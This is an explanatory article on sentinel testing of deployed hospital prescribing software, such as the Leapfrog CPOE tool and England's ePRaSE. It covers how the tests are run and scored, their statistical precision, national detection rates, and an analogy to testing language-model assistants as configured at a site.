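# Testing AI Systems as Deployed with Seeded Dangerous Cases

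## What is a sentinel test, and why run it on the deployed system?

A sentinel test is a safety check on software that is already in use. An organisation's staff enter made-up but dangerous cases into the system they use every day and record whether it catches the danger. Hospitals have run such tests the longest. Since 2008, hospitals in the United States have entered unsafe drug orders for fictitious patients into their own ordering software.

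A sentinel test can use methotrexate, for example, which doctors prescribe for some cancers and, in smaller amounts, for rheumatoid arthritis. Arthritis patients normally take it once a week. In the test, a clinician opens the record of a fictional arthritis patient and orders 7.5 mg by mouth every day. That is an ordinary weekly dose, but taken daily it adds up to 52.5 mg a week, which can kill. When the clinician signs the order, the hospital's live system either shows a warning or does not.

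*Results of the PA-PSRS Workgroup on Pharmacy Computer System Safety* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2007) reports that 30 hospitals in the state entered this order, and 27% of their systems detected it. Two years earlier, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, had run a similar test nationwide, and 29% of 182 systems caught the order. Both tests used pharmacy computers, where pharmacists enter orders, not the software that doctors use on the wards. The Pennsylvania hospitals volunteered, so their figure may not hold for the rest of the state.

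The order for daily methotrexate is a *sentinel case*, a made-up scenario containing a known danger, which testers enter to see whether the system handles it safely. (A "sentinel event" in a hospital is different. It is a serious injury to a real patient.) The tester knows the right response beforehand, so a missing warning counts as a failure. In ordinary use, nobody counts the warnings that should have appeared but did not. Testers also mix in *control cases*, harmless scenarios that should raise no alarm, because otherwise software that warned about every order would get a perfect score.

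A *site* is one organisation, such as a hospital, running its own configuration of a product. The *configuration* is everything the site sets in the product or connects to it: which alerts are on, their thresholds, the links to laboratory and other data, and each user's permissions.

### Inside a hospital ordering system

The software in question is computerised provider (or physician) order entry, CPOE for short. Clinicians type drug and test orders into it instead of writing them on paper. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) adds that CPOE brings the order together with the patient's laboratory and prescription data and then checks it for errors. (The Leapfrog Group is a US coalition of employers and other buyers of health care, and it runs the best-known hospital sentinel test.)

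*Decision support* is the part of an ordering system that checks an order and warns, guides or blocks. A hospital can have order entry with very little decision support. Eric Pifer, then chief medical informatics officer of the University of Pennsylvania Health System, complained to Roop (2007) in *CPOE Check-up* that hospital executives tended to think paying for CPOE had bought them decision support as well.

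*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) sorts the checks into two groups. Basic decision support covers allergies, interactions between two drugs, duplicate treatment, a wrong route into the body and a single dose that is too large. These checks need little information about the patient. Advanced decision support covers the total daily dose, the patient's age, diagnosis and laboratory results, and the follow-up orders that some drugs require. Daily methotrexate calls for an advanced check because the drug, the route and the single dose are all acceptable, and the software can detect the danger only by checking the frequency against the diagnosis.

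Hospitals mostly buy the rules for these checks as part of a *knowledge base*, a database of drug facts and rules that decision support uses to produce alerts. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) studied one called Medi-Span, which screens orders for interactions, allergies, doses, diagnoses, pregnancy and several other hazards. Each hospital then decides which alerts its clinicians see.

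A check can be lost between the database and the doctor. In Pennsylvania, 67% of the pharmacy systems had a direct link to the laboratory, yet only 30% warned about an order for potassium and phosphorus for a patient whose potassium was already high. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also says that a knowledge base may hold dose limits for a drug taken on a regular schedule but limited information on one-off doses. If somebody then orders a huge single dose, no alert appears, and the user may not be told that the software never checked it. The absence of an alert can therefore mean that the order is fine, that the rule does not exist, or that somebody at the hospital switched it off.

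The main reason to test the system as deployed is that local choices can change how well it performs. *The Leapfrog Group's CPOE Standard and Evaluation Tool* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2008), written by four people who worked on the tool, explains that hospitals cannot simply turn decision support on. Staff have to work out how to apply it within local policy and practice, so the developers chose to test installed systems rather than products as sold. Staff may also be wrong about how well their own system works. Pifer's hospital piloted the tool in 2005 expecting perfect scores on drug interactions and allergies, and did not get them. The effect of local choices can be large. Co and colleagues found that Medi-Span with every alert enabled scored 94% on the Leapfrog test, while hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018.

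### When the product contains a language model

The hospital evidence mostly concerns rule-based software, which produces the same alert every time for the same patient, order and settings. A language model generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing, and it may answer the same question differently each time. So the hospital evidence applies to newer AI only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for configuration, because a language-model product usually has more layers between the developer and the user than an ordering system does.

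Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant built on a language model, and a doctor asks it to draft the daily methotrexate order. The outcome depends on at least these things:

- **The model version.** Developers replace their models often, and a hospital that has not fixed a version may get a new one without having decided anything.
- **The instructions**, a text that the vendor or the site places ahead of every conversation. A line telling the model to keep replies short and leave dosing to the doctor could remove the warning.
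- **The retrieved documents.** Many products search the site's own files and pass the model whatever looks relevant. If the methotrexate guideline is out of date, or the search misses it, the model works from something else.
- **The tools**, meaning other programs that the model can call, such as a lookup of diagnoses. If the lookup comes back empty, the arthritis is missing from the material on which the model bases its reply.
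- **The filters**, separate checks on what goes into the model and what comes out. A filter against talk of lethal doses could delete a correct warning.
- **The permissions**, which settle what records the assistant can read and whether it can place an order or only draft one.
- **The interface.** A warning in the fifth paragraph of a reply, below the edge of the window, may never reach the doctor.

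A new version is a new model, but any of the other six can change the output, or what the doctor sees of it, while the model stays the same. A test of the model alone would not detect such a change.

### What other kinds of testing can and cannot see

Most of what the public hears about AI performance comes from laboratory benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers put to a model under controlled conditions. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and can compare models over thousands of questions. But they leave out a hospital's guideline, lookups and filters, so the score measures the model and not the system deployed at any particular site.

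Product certification has a similar gap. From 2009 the US government paid hospitals and clinics to adopt electronic records, provided the products were certified. Authorised bodies reviewed each product before installation. Co and colleagues point out that these bodies did not look at which alerts a hospital had chosen to use, because testing every hospital's installation was impractical. Certification can therefore establish that a product is capable of a check, but not that the check is on at a given site. The choice of test cases also matters, and the Pew Charitable Trusts observed that the standard US cases for testing usability do not overlap with the most common safety hazards. Assurance is weaker still in England. Manufacturers there assess their own compliance with the relevant standards when they apply for a place on a National Health Service (NHS) purchasing list, according to HSSIB's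 *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), a report by the country's health safety investigator.

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave by any means the testers can think of. It finds failures that nobody had listed, which a sentinel test cannot do. But two red teams rarely try the same things, so their findings do not give a rate that can be compared between hospitals or between years. Much red teaming also imitates hostile users, whereas the methotrexate order is the sort of mistake a tired doctor makes in good faith.

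In a silent trial, a site runs the system on its real patients but hides the output from staff, and later compares it with what the clinicians decided or what happened to the patients. This tests the system on real data and a real mix of cases without putting anyone at risk from a bad answer. But a silent trial can miss rare dangers. If a daily methotrexate order turns up once in several years, a three-month trial will probably contain none, so a clean result won't show whether the system handles one safely. Because the output is hidden, the trial also can't show how doctors respond to it.

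The remaining method is to monitor real cases after launch, through incident reports and records of ignored warnings. Only monitoring can show actual injuries, but it misses most of them. David Classen, a University of Utah physician who helped develop the Leapfrog tool, told a conference in 2012 that even leading hospitals with voluntary reporting recorded a very small percentage of the harm to their patients, according to Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *Patient Safety and Health IT*. HSSIB found in 2026 that England's formal reporting routes still did not reliably capture or share what staff learn about the safety of prescribing software.

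Monitoring and sentinel testing work best together, because real incidents can be turned into test cases. One Pennsylvania hospital reported a 30-year-old patient with simultaneous orders for two painkillers, Percocet and Darvocet, both of which contain acetaminophen (paracetamol). Together the orders allowed more than 10,750 mg of acetaminophen a day. The maximum is 4,000 mg, but neither the ordering system nor the pharmacy computer stopped the orders. The patient received 5,200 mg on the second day and escaped severe liver damage. The 2007 test then included the same pair of drugs, and 93% of systems flagged it. Nearly all of the Leapfrog scenarios come from real injuries and deaths, according to Classen and colleagues.

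Sentinel tests cover only a few dozen known dangers, and a warning on the screen does not prove that a doctor would heed it. They also check only the system the tester types into. Staff at Duke University Hospital made this complaint in *The Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2010). Duke had turned off duplicate-treatment warnings for doctors but kept them in the pharmacy's system, where a pharmacist reviews each order before dispensing. Duke got no credit for the pharmacy warnings in its Leapfrog score. The paediatric test also bypassed Duke's dosing guidance. The software normally proposes safe doses from a child's age and weight, but the script required the tester to enter a fixed dose.

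Duke moved the alerts because doctors were overriding roughly 90% of drug-interaction warnings. But Classen and colleagues answer the general argument fairly by pointing out that the test scenarios come from cases in which patients were injured or died even with a pharmacist's review, so relying on the pharmacist alone removes a layer of protection. A low score shows that the ordering system did not warn, but it does not show whether the hospital as a whole would have stopped the drug.

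### Where the hospital test came from

Testing with seeded drug orders predates the Leapfrog tool. In 1999 ISMP published a field test of pharmacy computers, based on errors reported to its own programme. The news report *Computer systems fail to spot harmful interactions* states that four of the 307 systems caught all ten unsafe orders, and 62% missed lethal overdoses of the cancer drugs cisplatin or vincristine. ISMP repeated the test in 2005, and Pennsylvania followed with its own test in 2007.

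The Leapfrog Group made CPOE one of its first three safety goals in 2000. Under its early standard, doctors had to enter at least 75% of drug orders by computer, and the hospital had to demonstrate that its system could alert them to at least half of common, serious prescribing errors. Relias Media's *The Leapfrog Group's CPOE patient safety standard* also lists a requirement that doctors document having seen a warning before they override it. Work on a test for the standard began only in 2001, when 2% to 3% of hospitals had fully working CPOE, and hospitals could first take the test in May 2008. (Co and colleagues date the release to 2009, the year Leapfrog planned to start publishing scores.) The thresholds are now 85% of orders and 60% of errors.

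Sources differ on who designed the tool. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2021) names First Consulting Group, a consulting firm, and ISMP. A second version from the Leapfrog Group (2021) and the 2026 edition name experts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah. Roop, writing before the launch, describes First Consulting Group as the developer and ISMP as one of its advisers, and ISMP's pharmacy orders served as the starting set. The firm had become Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) by the time of *Leapfrog* (2008), a news report on the first results. Classen was then both chief medical officer of CSC's healthcare business and an associate professor at Utah. The older credit probably names the organisations that did the original work, and the newer one names the institutions where the researchers behind it held academic posts.

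*Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) gave the idea its most prominent backing. This report from the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, observed that these products often need substantial work on site before they are complete. It recommended that two federal agencies work with vendors and hospitals to promote safety testing after deployment, aimed at the most common and most harmful risks. The committee behind the report knew of one such test, Leapfrog's. Classen sat on that committee, so the endorsement was not wholly independent of the test's makers, but the case for testing installed systems does not depend on who made the test. England now has a similar test called ePRaSE (ePrescribing Risk and Safety Evaluation), and in May 2026 HSSIB encouraged manufacturers and NHS organisations to take part in it.

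## How is a test run and scored?

The Leapfrog test and England's ePRaSE each take a few hours of typing and produce a set of percentages. Leapfrog scores the hospital system's response to each order as right or wrong. ePRaSE also considers how forceful the response was, so a warning that earns full marks for one order can earn partial marks for a more dangerous one.

### Writing the cases

A sentinel case for an ordering system pairs an order with a patient for whom it is wrong. For example, potassium chloride at 20 mEq a day is a routine prescription, and it becomes a sentinel case only when the writers assign it to a patient whose blood results rule it out. They therefore have to invent both the prescription and a medical record containing the fact that should trigger the alert.

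Leapfrog's writers based most of their cases on real injuries and deaths, and also used published research, ISMP's experience and the judgement of specialists in ordering systems, according to The Leapfrog Group's *Leapfrog Group Report on CPOE Evaluation Tool Results* (2010). Classen and colleagues mention that the cases were revised in 2010 and 2017, mainly because hospitals had changed which drugs they stocked. The cases were revised again in 2025. Co and colleagues explain that the developers also dropped drug allergies as a test category because hospitals had done consistently well on them since 2018, though the fictitious patients still have allergies on their records, as real patients do. Removing an easy category lowers scores even if no system gets worse, so results from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

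### Running the Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) divide the test into seven steps, all completed on the same day. A coordinator at the hospital logs in and downloads a list of 9 to 13 fictitious patients, though Co and colleagues give the range as 10 to 14. Each patient has an age, sex, weight, height, allergies, diagnosis and laboratory results.

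Staff then admit these patients as if they were real. Registration clerks assign them beds, the laboratory enters the results, and nurses add diagnoses and allergies if that is normally their job. If results normally come through a separate laboratory system, the test results should too, so that a broken link between the two systems can show up as missed alerts. Staff do this in the production system, the live software that clinicians use, or in an exact copy with the same decision support rules. A hospital that uses the live system has to warn other departments first, so that nobody dispenses the drugs or issues bills for the test patients.

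The coordinator downloads the orders only after this. A prescriber who regularly orders drugs at that hospital enters each one and signs it, because some warnings appear only at signing. The prescriber then writes down how the system responded and cancels the order before going on to the next, because an old order can set off an alert on a new one.

Pharmacists, nurses and informatics staff are not allowed to stand in for the prescriber. If the hospital checks some groups of doctors less than others, it has to test at the lowest level of checking. Each hospital in a chain must take the test, even if they all use the same ordering system, because the Leapfrog Group expects setup and use to differ between hospitals.

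The team has three hours to enter the patients and another three for the remaining steps, from the orders to the final answers. Most hospitals need less than three hours in total. A hospital that runs over time gets no score and must wait 120 days to try again. The team copies the prescriber's notes onto an online form, and someone the chief executive has chosen affirms that the notes reflect the system as prescribers use it. The score appears immediately.

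The report to the hospital contains an overall score and a score for each category of danger. It also lists any potentially fatal orders that the system missed and any low-priority orders that set off an alert. It does not list the other misses, so a hospital with a poor score on age-related dangers must work out for itself which drugs the system failed to flag. The Leapfrog Group explains that its stock of cases is limited and costly to expand, so full disclosure would favour hospitals that had taken the test before. For a similar reason, Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different version of the test, generated at random from a larger set.

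### What counts as a correct response

The prescriber records both alerts that interrupt the order and less intrusive signals, such as a coloured flag at the side of the screen or a prompt to order a blood test. Information that appears only after an extra click does not count, and neither does a laboratory value shown without colour or another sign of a problem, or a message that goes only to a pharmacist.

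Many systems offer a menu of standard doses, which may not include the dangerous one. The prescriber then has to try typing it in. If the software rejects the dose, the hospital gets credit for stopping the error, but if it accepts the dose without a warning, the hospital gets no credit, even though the dose wasn't on the menu.

The response also has to concern the danger in question. The online form asks, for instance, whether the prescriber received advice about an excessive dose, so an unrelated message about the hospital's preferred brand earns nothing. The practice test, for which the Leapfrog Group publishes the answers, has one order from each of the eight current categories:

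| Category | Practice order | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate combination | Citalopram with metoclopramide | Advice about the combination |
| Excessive dose | Phenytoin, 1,000 mg by mouth daily | Advice about the dose, or refusal of the dose or frequency |
| Laboratory results | Potassium chloride, 20 mEq by mouth daily | Advice based on the patient's results |
| Route | Hydroxyzine, 50 mg into a vein | Advice about the route, or refusal of it |
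| Age | Amitriptyline, 100 mg at bedtime | Advice based on the patient's age |
| Diagnosis | Ciprofloxacin, 500 mg twice daily | Advice based on the diagnosis |
| Monitoring | Warfarin, 5 mg daily | Prompt for blood tests, or a protocol under which the pharmacy always manages them |
| Excessive alerts | Docusate with magnesium hydroxide | No advice about the combination |

Duke's staff objected to the rule that pharmacists' work earns no credit, but the warfarin order is an exception to that rule. If the pharmacy always arranges the monitoring, the hospital can report that and have it count as correct.

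The last row is a control case. Docusate and magnesium hydroxide are both laxatives, and warning doctors about such a low-priority pair mostly teaches them to ignore warnings, so an alert on one of these orders counts as a wrong answer. The test also contains orders that should not trigger a warning in any hospital's system. A hospital that reports warnings on those has probably recorded something that did not happen, so the Leapfrog Group publishes its result as an incomplete evaluation and makes it wait 120 days. Classen and colleagues report that less than 1% of hospitals a year are disqualified, either for such reports or for running out of time.

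The Leapfrog Group's *The Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026) sets lower bands at 50% and 40%, below the 60% pass mark, and requires at least 20 usable orders for a hospital to get an overall score. The current Leapfrog Group factsheet describes the pass mark as the ability to alert prescribers to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. This is slightly inaccurate because the overall score now includes the excessive-alert orders, for which the system should give no alert. If five of a hospital's 45 usable orders were of that kind, a system with every alert switched off would still score 11%.

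### ePRaSE and its four grades

Heed's thesis, *How safe are electronic prescribing systems?* (2025), describes how a small board, mostly pharmacists, built the English test. Heed sat on that board but writes frankly about the test's faults. The test covers adult inpatients and is also a self-assessment. About 107 organisations completed the most recent release, according to Health Tech Digital's *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool* (2026).

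Leapfrog's cases mostly began as individual accidents, while Heed began with 170 risky prescribing situations from published lists, incident reports and national safety alerts. Experts rated these on a standard NHS risk scale, which multiplies how likely an event is, from 1 to 5, by how badly it would hurt the patient, also from 1 to 5. A score of 8 to 12 is high risk, and 15 or more is extreme. Forty-five experts agreed to take part, but only 15 completed the first round and 13 the second. By then the list had grown to 178 scenarios, and the experts reached consensus on 136.

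The board removed three of these because they unfold over several days. One was the antibiotic vancomycin, given for more than four doses without a blood level. ePRaSE covers only the moment of prescribing, so it cannot pose that problem. (Leapfrog comes a little closer with its monitoring category, which checks whether the system prompts for blood tests at the start.)

The second version of ePRaSE, which hospitals used from October 2022 to January 2023, has 92 dangerous scenarios and 22 controls, spread across 38 fictitious patients. Each hospital gets 15 patients with three prescribing tasks each, 45 in all. Five tasks are the same everywhere, and the software picks the others at random. The five are:

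- insulin in millilitres instead of units
- the concentrated insulin Toujeo, with its strength of 300 units per millilitre entered as the dose
- methotrexate at the wrong frequency for a patient who does not have cancer
- trimethoprim, an antibiotic, for a patient already taking methotrexate
- valproate, an epilepsy drug, for somebody who could become pregnant.

Every hospital therefore faces the same few errors, which the ePRaSE board considered national priorities. The right response to the insulin errors and the methotrexate frequency error is to make the order impossible, while guidance is enough for trimethoprim and valproate.

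After each task, the tester records whether the system prevented the prescription, allowed it with some intervention, or allowed it with none. The grade depends on that response and on the experts' risk rating:

| Risk of the order | System prevents it | System intervenes but allows it | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Good mitigation | Some mitigation | No mitigation |
| High | Over-mitigation | Good mitigation | No mitigation |
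| Low or none | Over-mitigation | Over-mitigation | Correct |

The hospital gets back the percentage of scenarios in each grade, overall and for each type of check. ePRaSE reports over-mitigation separately and does not subtract marks for it.

### What the grades add, and what they cost

ePRaSE's grades measure how forceful a response is, which Leapfrog's scoring does not. Suppose a hospital's system shows a warning for daily methotrexate, and the doctor can dismiss it with one click. Leapfrog's scoring counts that warning as a correct response, just as it would count an outright block. ePRaSE grades the warning as some mitigation, because a busy doctor may click past it and the overdose can kill. A response can also be too forceful. A system that blocks every prescription of trimethoprim with methotrexate would pass on Leapfrog's scoring, but ePRaSE grades it as over-mitigation. Doctors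 should avoid the pair where they can, but occasionally a patient needs both, and the doctor then has to watch for bone marrow damage.

A hospital could get full marks for detection from Leapfrog by answering every dangerous order with the same dismissible pop-up, even if its doctors ignored the pop-ups. ePRaSE would at least show that the system never blocked the orders it should have blocked.

A drawback is that the grades depend on whether the experts rated a risk high or extreme. Suppose they rate an error 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity. The score is 12, so the risk is high and a block counts as over-mitigation. If they rate the severity 5 instead, the score is 15, the risk is extreme, and the same block counts as good mitigation. With only 13 experts in the final round, some scenarios near the boundary could easily have fallen on the other side. Leapfrog's scoring avoids this problem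 because it gives a warning and a block the same credit.

The other drawback is inconsistency. Heed interviewed or observed 32 health professionals from 22 hospitals, who recorded similar responses in different ways. The first version of ePRaSE included a question about a "system intervention", which some testers took to mean a pop-up. They left out less noticeable help, such as prefilled fields, so their systems looked worse than they were.

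The second version had the opposite flaw and could credit a system with catching an error it had missed. It let testers record that they had overridden part of an order sentence, which is a prewritten combination of dose, route and frequency. One task was to prescribe the antibiotic cefuroxime every eight hours by the wrong route, under the skin. Some systems offered "three times a day" but not "every 8 hours". If a tester recorded changing the frequency as an override, the test would credit the system with catching the wrong route, even though it had not reacted to the route.

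Unrelated alerts caused the same problem. Heed watched one tester prescribe clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin, two drugs that interact. The system displayed a message that only asked for the reason and duration of the antibiotic course. The tester truthfully recorded an intervention, and ePRaSE graded it as good mitigation of the drug interaction. Another participant was puzzled by a decent score for checks against laboratory results, because that hospital's system had no such checks.

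Most of this trouble comes from the answer form, not from having four grades. Each option on Leapfrog's form specifies the danger, so the message about the antibiotic course would have earned nothing there. Heed recommends the same remedy for ePRaSE, counting only a response of the right type as good mitigation, which would keep the four grades. Testers would still need some judgement, and one who has to distinguish a block from an intervention has more chances to be wrong than one who only has to notice a warning.

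Other differences come from how hospitals run the test. An informatics pharmacist usually completes ePRaSE, often alone, whereas Leapfrog requires a regular prescriber. Almost all of Heed's participants used a copy of their system, which did not always match the live one. One participant's copy showed no valproate warning, though the participant expected the live system to show one.

Testers also made copying errors. One recorded a patient with an allergy as having none. Another was supposed to order methotrexate once daily but entered it as once weekly without noticing, and explained afterwards, "That's the pharmacist in me." Such errors remove the danger from the case before the system can respond, and a prescriber taking the Leapfrog test could make them too.

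Heed notes that nobody has formally checked the reliability of ePRaSE's scoring. As a first step, one participant proposed having several prescribers in the same hospital take the test to see whether their scores agree. Heed, Heed and colleagues (2025), writing in the *Journal of Patient Safety*, also report that users found ePRaSE useful but that the way responses are recorded needs refinement.

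### Calculating the detection rate

The basic formula behind a Leapfrog score is a simple fraction:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{correctly alerted orders}}{\text{orderable orders}}$$

An order is orderable if the hospital's system offers the drug in some form. If the system refuses the dangerous dose, route or frequency, that counts as a correct alert. The overall score now uses the same fraction but includes the excessive-alert orders, and the numerator also counts the orders for which the system correctly gives no alert.

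Classen and colleagues exclude an order from both the numerator and the denominator of the score if the hospital does not stock the drug or its prescribers cannot order it for some other reason. If the drug is available but the system has no function for the relevant check, the order stays in the denominator and counts as a miss.

If the drug is missing, the prescriber can't enter the order, so the test can't measure how the system would have responded. A doctor using the same software couldn't make that mistake with a real patient either. Counting the order as a miss would penalise hospitals with short drug lists, and counting it as a catch would reward them. If the alert function is missing, the order goes through without a warning, as it would for a real patient, and this is the failure the test is meant to find. Leaving these orders out of the score would also let a hospital raise its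 score by switching checks off.

Under this rule, an order can drop out of scoring even if the software would have protected the patient. This happens when the software automatically replaces the ordered drug with a safe one and offers no way to enter the original, so the prescriber has to mark the drug as not orderable. A case with two drugs also drops out if the hospital lacks either one. Two hospitals with different drug lists are therefore scored on somewhat different orders, even before Leapfrog's random selection.

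Suppose a hospital receives 50 dangerous orders. It does not stock the drugs in four of them, which leaves 46. The system responds correctly to 30 of those.

$$\frac{30}{46} \approx 65\%$$

The hospital passes. Suppose that ten of its 16 misses were orders that depend on the patient's age or diagnosis, and that the system has no such checks. If Leapfrog excluded those ten, the same software would score 30 out of 36, or 83%.

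These numbers are close to those of a real test. The adult version had 50 orders when the Leapfrog Group published its 2010 results, and 187 hospitals processed 8,716 orders in total. That is about 47 per hospital, so a typical hospital probably lost three or four of the 50.

### How precise is one hospital's score?

A test with 46 usable orders is a small sample of the dangerous orders that doctors could write. If the 46 were a random sample of them, the usual 95% margin of error would be

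$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{46}} \approx 0.14$$

where *p* is the detection rate and *n* is the number of usable orders. The hospital's score is then 65%, give or take 14 percentage points, or anything from 51% to 79%. The pass mark of 60% is well inside that range. In fact, three more misses would have left the hospital with 27 out of 46, or 59%, and it would have failed. Leapfrog's middle bands are only ten points wide, so a hospital's band says rather little about how it would do on a different set of orders.

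The margin does not mean that the score would move by 14 points if the hospital took the same test again the next day. With fixed rules, the hospital would get 30 out of 46 again, and again after that, unless somebody changed the settings or the prescriber recorded a response differently. The uncertainty is about the orders that nobody entered. (With a language model, variation between runs adds to it.)

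Scores for smaller groups of orders are much less certain. Forty-six orders over eight categories is about six per category, so one order changes a category score by around 17 points. If a hospital catches four out of six, the 95% range is roughly 22% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use. The 187 adult tests in the 2010 report contained only 311 potentially fatal orders, fewer than two per hospital. A missed fatal order is still worth fixing at once, but one or two orders are too few to estimate what share of such errors a system would catch.

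A hospital would need about 350 usable orders to reduce the margin of error from 14 points to five. Entering the orders for the current test takes a prescriber about an hour, so if that test still has about 50 orders, entering 350 would take most of a working day.

The assumption of a random sample also only partly holds, because the writers chose cases that were dangerous and that software could plausibly catch. Leapfrog draws each hospital's version from that set, so the margin is a reasonable guide to how the hospital would do on other cases in the set, though it may be too wide. Systems often catch nearly all of one type of error and hardly any of another, so if every version has the same mix of types, a hospital's score should vary less between versions than the formula suggests.

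The mix of errors is the bigger problem for the errors that doctors actually make. A system might catch 90% of simple errors, such as a wrong route, and 40% of those that depend on the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results. It would score 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. At a hospital where four out of five errors are simple, it would catch 80% of them all, and where one in five is simple, it would catch 50%. Adding more test cases in the same proportions would not narrow that gap. The hospital would need to know how often its own doctors make each kind of error.

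## What share of dangerous orders do deployed systems catch?

The average US hospital that took the Leapfrog test in 2018 caught about two thirds of the dangerous orders, up from just over half in 2009. Systems caught nearly every order for a drug the patient was allergic to, but only a third of orders that were wrong for the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals have probably improved since 2018, though changes to the test make it hard to say by how much.

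### The first results

The Leapfrog Group published the first national results in 2010. They cover 214 hospitals that took the test between June 2008 and January 2010. The adult version was taken by 187 hospitals and the children's version by 37, including ten that took both. Systems gave no appropriate warning for 52% of the orders in the adult tests and 42.1% in the children's tests. For potentially fatal orders, the rates were lower, at 32.8% in the adult tests and 33.9% in the children's.

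In 2008 a hospital got credit just for taking the test, and its score didn't count towards its public rating until 2009. Nearly all of the hospitals did better on a second run, after adjusting their systems and protocols, so the software could probably already have done many of the missing checks.

Researchers later studied 41 children's hospitals over two years. Their systems caught 62% of the dangerous orders on average, with a range of 23% to 91%. Hospitals that had used CPOE for longer did no better on their first test. After the first test, scores rose by about four percentage points a year. Fierce Healthcare's *CPOE effectiveness varies among pediatric hospitals* reports that systems caught 99.2% of allergy errors, 81.1% of excessive single doses and 70.2% of excessive daily doses, but only 28.9% of orders that conflicted with the child's diagnosis.

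### The national average from 2009 to 2018

The largest published study is the one by Classen and colleagues, who collected every completed adult test from 2009 to 2018. That gave them 2,314 hospitals and 8,657 hospital-years, where a hospital-year is one hospital's result for one year. These were the average detection rates:

| Type of order | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
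| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug and allergy | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug and diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Drug and age | 17.7% (2011, its first year) | 33.2% |

Progress was also slow in the middle of the period. Health Data Management's *CPOE use nearly universal, but hospitals at risk for drug errors* reports that systems at 1,750 hospitals missed 39% of harmful orders in 2015, little better than the year before.

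There is something odd about the table. Basic and advanced checks each improved by about 16 points, yet the overall score rose by less than 12. If the overall score is roughly a weighted average of the two groups, this can happen only if the test came to contain more of the harder orders. Let *w* be the share of basic orders in the test. Then for 2009

$$53.9 = 69.8w + 29.6(1-w), \quad \text{so } w \approx 0.60$$

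and for 2018

$$65.6 = 85.6w + 46.1(1-w), \quad \text{so } w \approx 0.49$$

Basic orders seem to have gone from about 60% of the test to about half. The age category, which joined the test in 2011 and had some of the lowest scores, would explain part of that. With the 2018 mix of orders, the 2009 systems would have scored about 49%, so the real improvement was probably closer to 16 points than to 12. (This is approximate, because the published figures are averages of hospital scores and not counts of orders.)

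Hospitals' miss rate fell from 30.2% to 14.4% on basic checks and from 70.4% to 53.9% on advanced checks. Classen and colleagues also write that basic checks improved far more than advanced ones. This is true proportionally, since misses fell by more than half on basic checks and by less than a quarter on advanced ones, but advanced checks improved slightly more in percentage points.

### Why checks on diagnosis, age and laboratory results lag

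A smaller study gives the average score in all ten categories. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared test scores with doctors' opinions of their software at 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. The hospitals' overall average was 67.3%, close to the national figure, so their category scores are probably representative of other hospitals.

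| Category | Detection rate | What the check needs besides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 98.1% | The patient's allergy list |
| Route | 94.0% | Nothing |
| Single dose | 88.2% | Usually nothing |
| Daily dose | 87.7% | Usually nothing |
| Drug interaction | 77.5% | The patient's other drugs |
| Duplicate treatment | 70.4% | The patient's other drugs |
| Laboratory results | 52.4% | Recent blood results |
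| Monitoring | 32.6% | A way to prompt for a blood test |
| Diagnosis | 32.4% | An up-to-date diagnosis in coded form |
| Age | 31.4% | The patient's age |

Daily dose counts as an advanced check in these studies, although hospitals do about as well on it as on single doses. The other four advanced categories average only 37%.

One reason for the gap is that hospitals can prevent some errors without an alert. Co and colleagues describe hospitals whose ordering menus offer only the intravenous route for vincristine, a cancer drug that can kill if injected into the spinal canal. This probably also explains why hospitals using Medi-Span caught 95.3% of the wrong routes in their study, while Medi-Span tested on its own caught only 50%, even with every alert enabled. A menu can't solve the problem of propranolol, a beta-blocker that many patients take safely but that can set off an attack in someone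 with asthma, because the software has to take the patient's asthma into account.

The system often lacks the patient information it needs to catch a dangerous order, or has it in a form it cannot use. A rule that reads the coded list of diagnoses will miss asthma if the doctor mentioned it only in a written note. Hospitals can also choose which diagnosis codes set off an alert, and leaving a code off that list has the same effect as a missing diagnosis. Pregnancy is particularly difficult because, as Co and colleagues explain, most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the record, even though knowledge bases can warn about drugs that harm a fetus. Laboratory checks need both a working link to the laboratory and a rule that uses the results, and the Pennsylvania pharmacy test found that many hospitals had the link but no warning.

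Missing data cannot explain the low score on age, however, because practically every hospital record contains the patient's age. The rules exist too, since Medi-Span caught all the age-related orders with every alert enabled, but the hospitals using it caught 22% of them in 2018. Hospitals most likely chose not to show these alerts. The age-related orders in the test are all for older patients and include drugs such as diazepam, which doctors should generally avoid in people over 65 but sometimes prescribe anyway. Hospitals have many older patients, so a warning on every such order would add considerably more alerts, and a hospital already worried about over-alerting might well leave the warning off.

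The monitoring prompt depends only on the drug, so the software needs no patient data to prompt for blood tests when someone orders warfarin. But in many hospitals pharmacists arrange these tests themselves, which is another partial explanation for the monitoring score. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) announces an answer option that gives credit for this, so some of the misses in 2017 and 2018 may have come from hospitals whose patients were getting the right tests.

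In a project report on updating the test, Bates (2019) warns that some hospitals may have achieved their high scores by over-alerting.

### Potentially fatal orders

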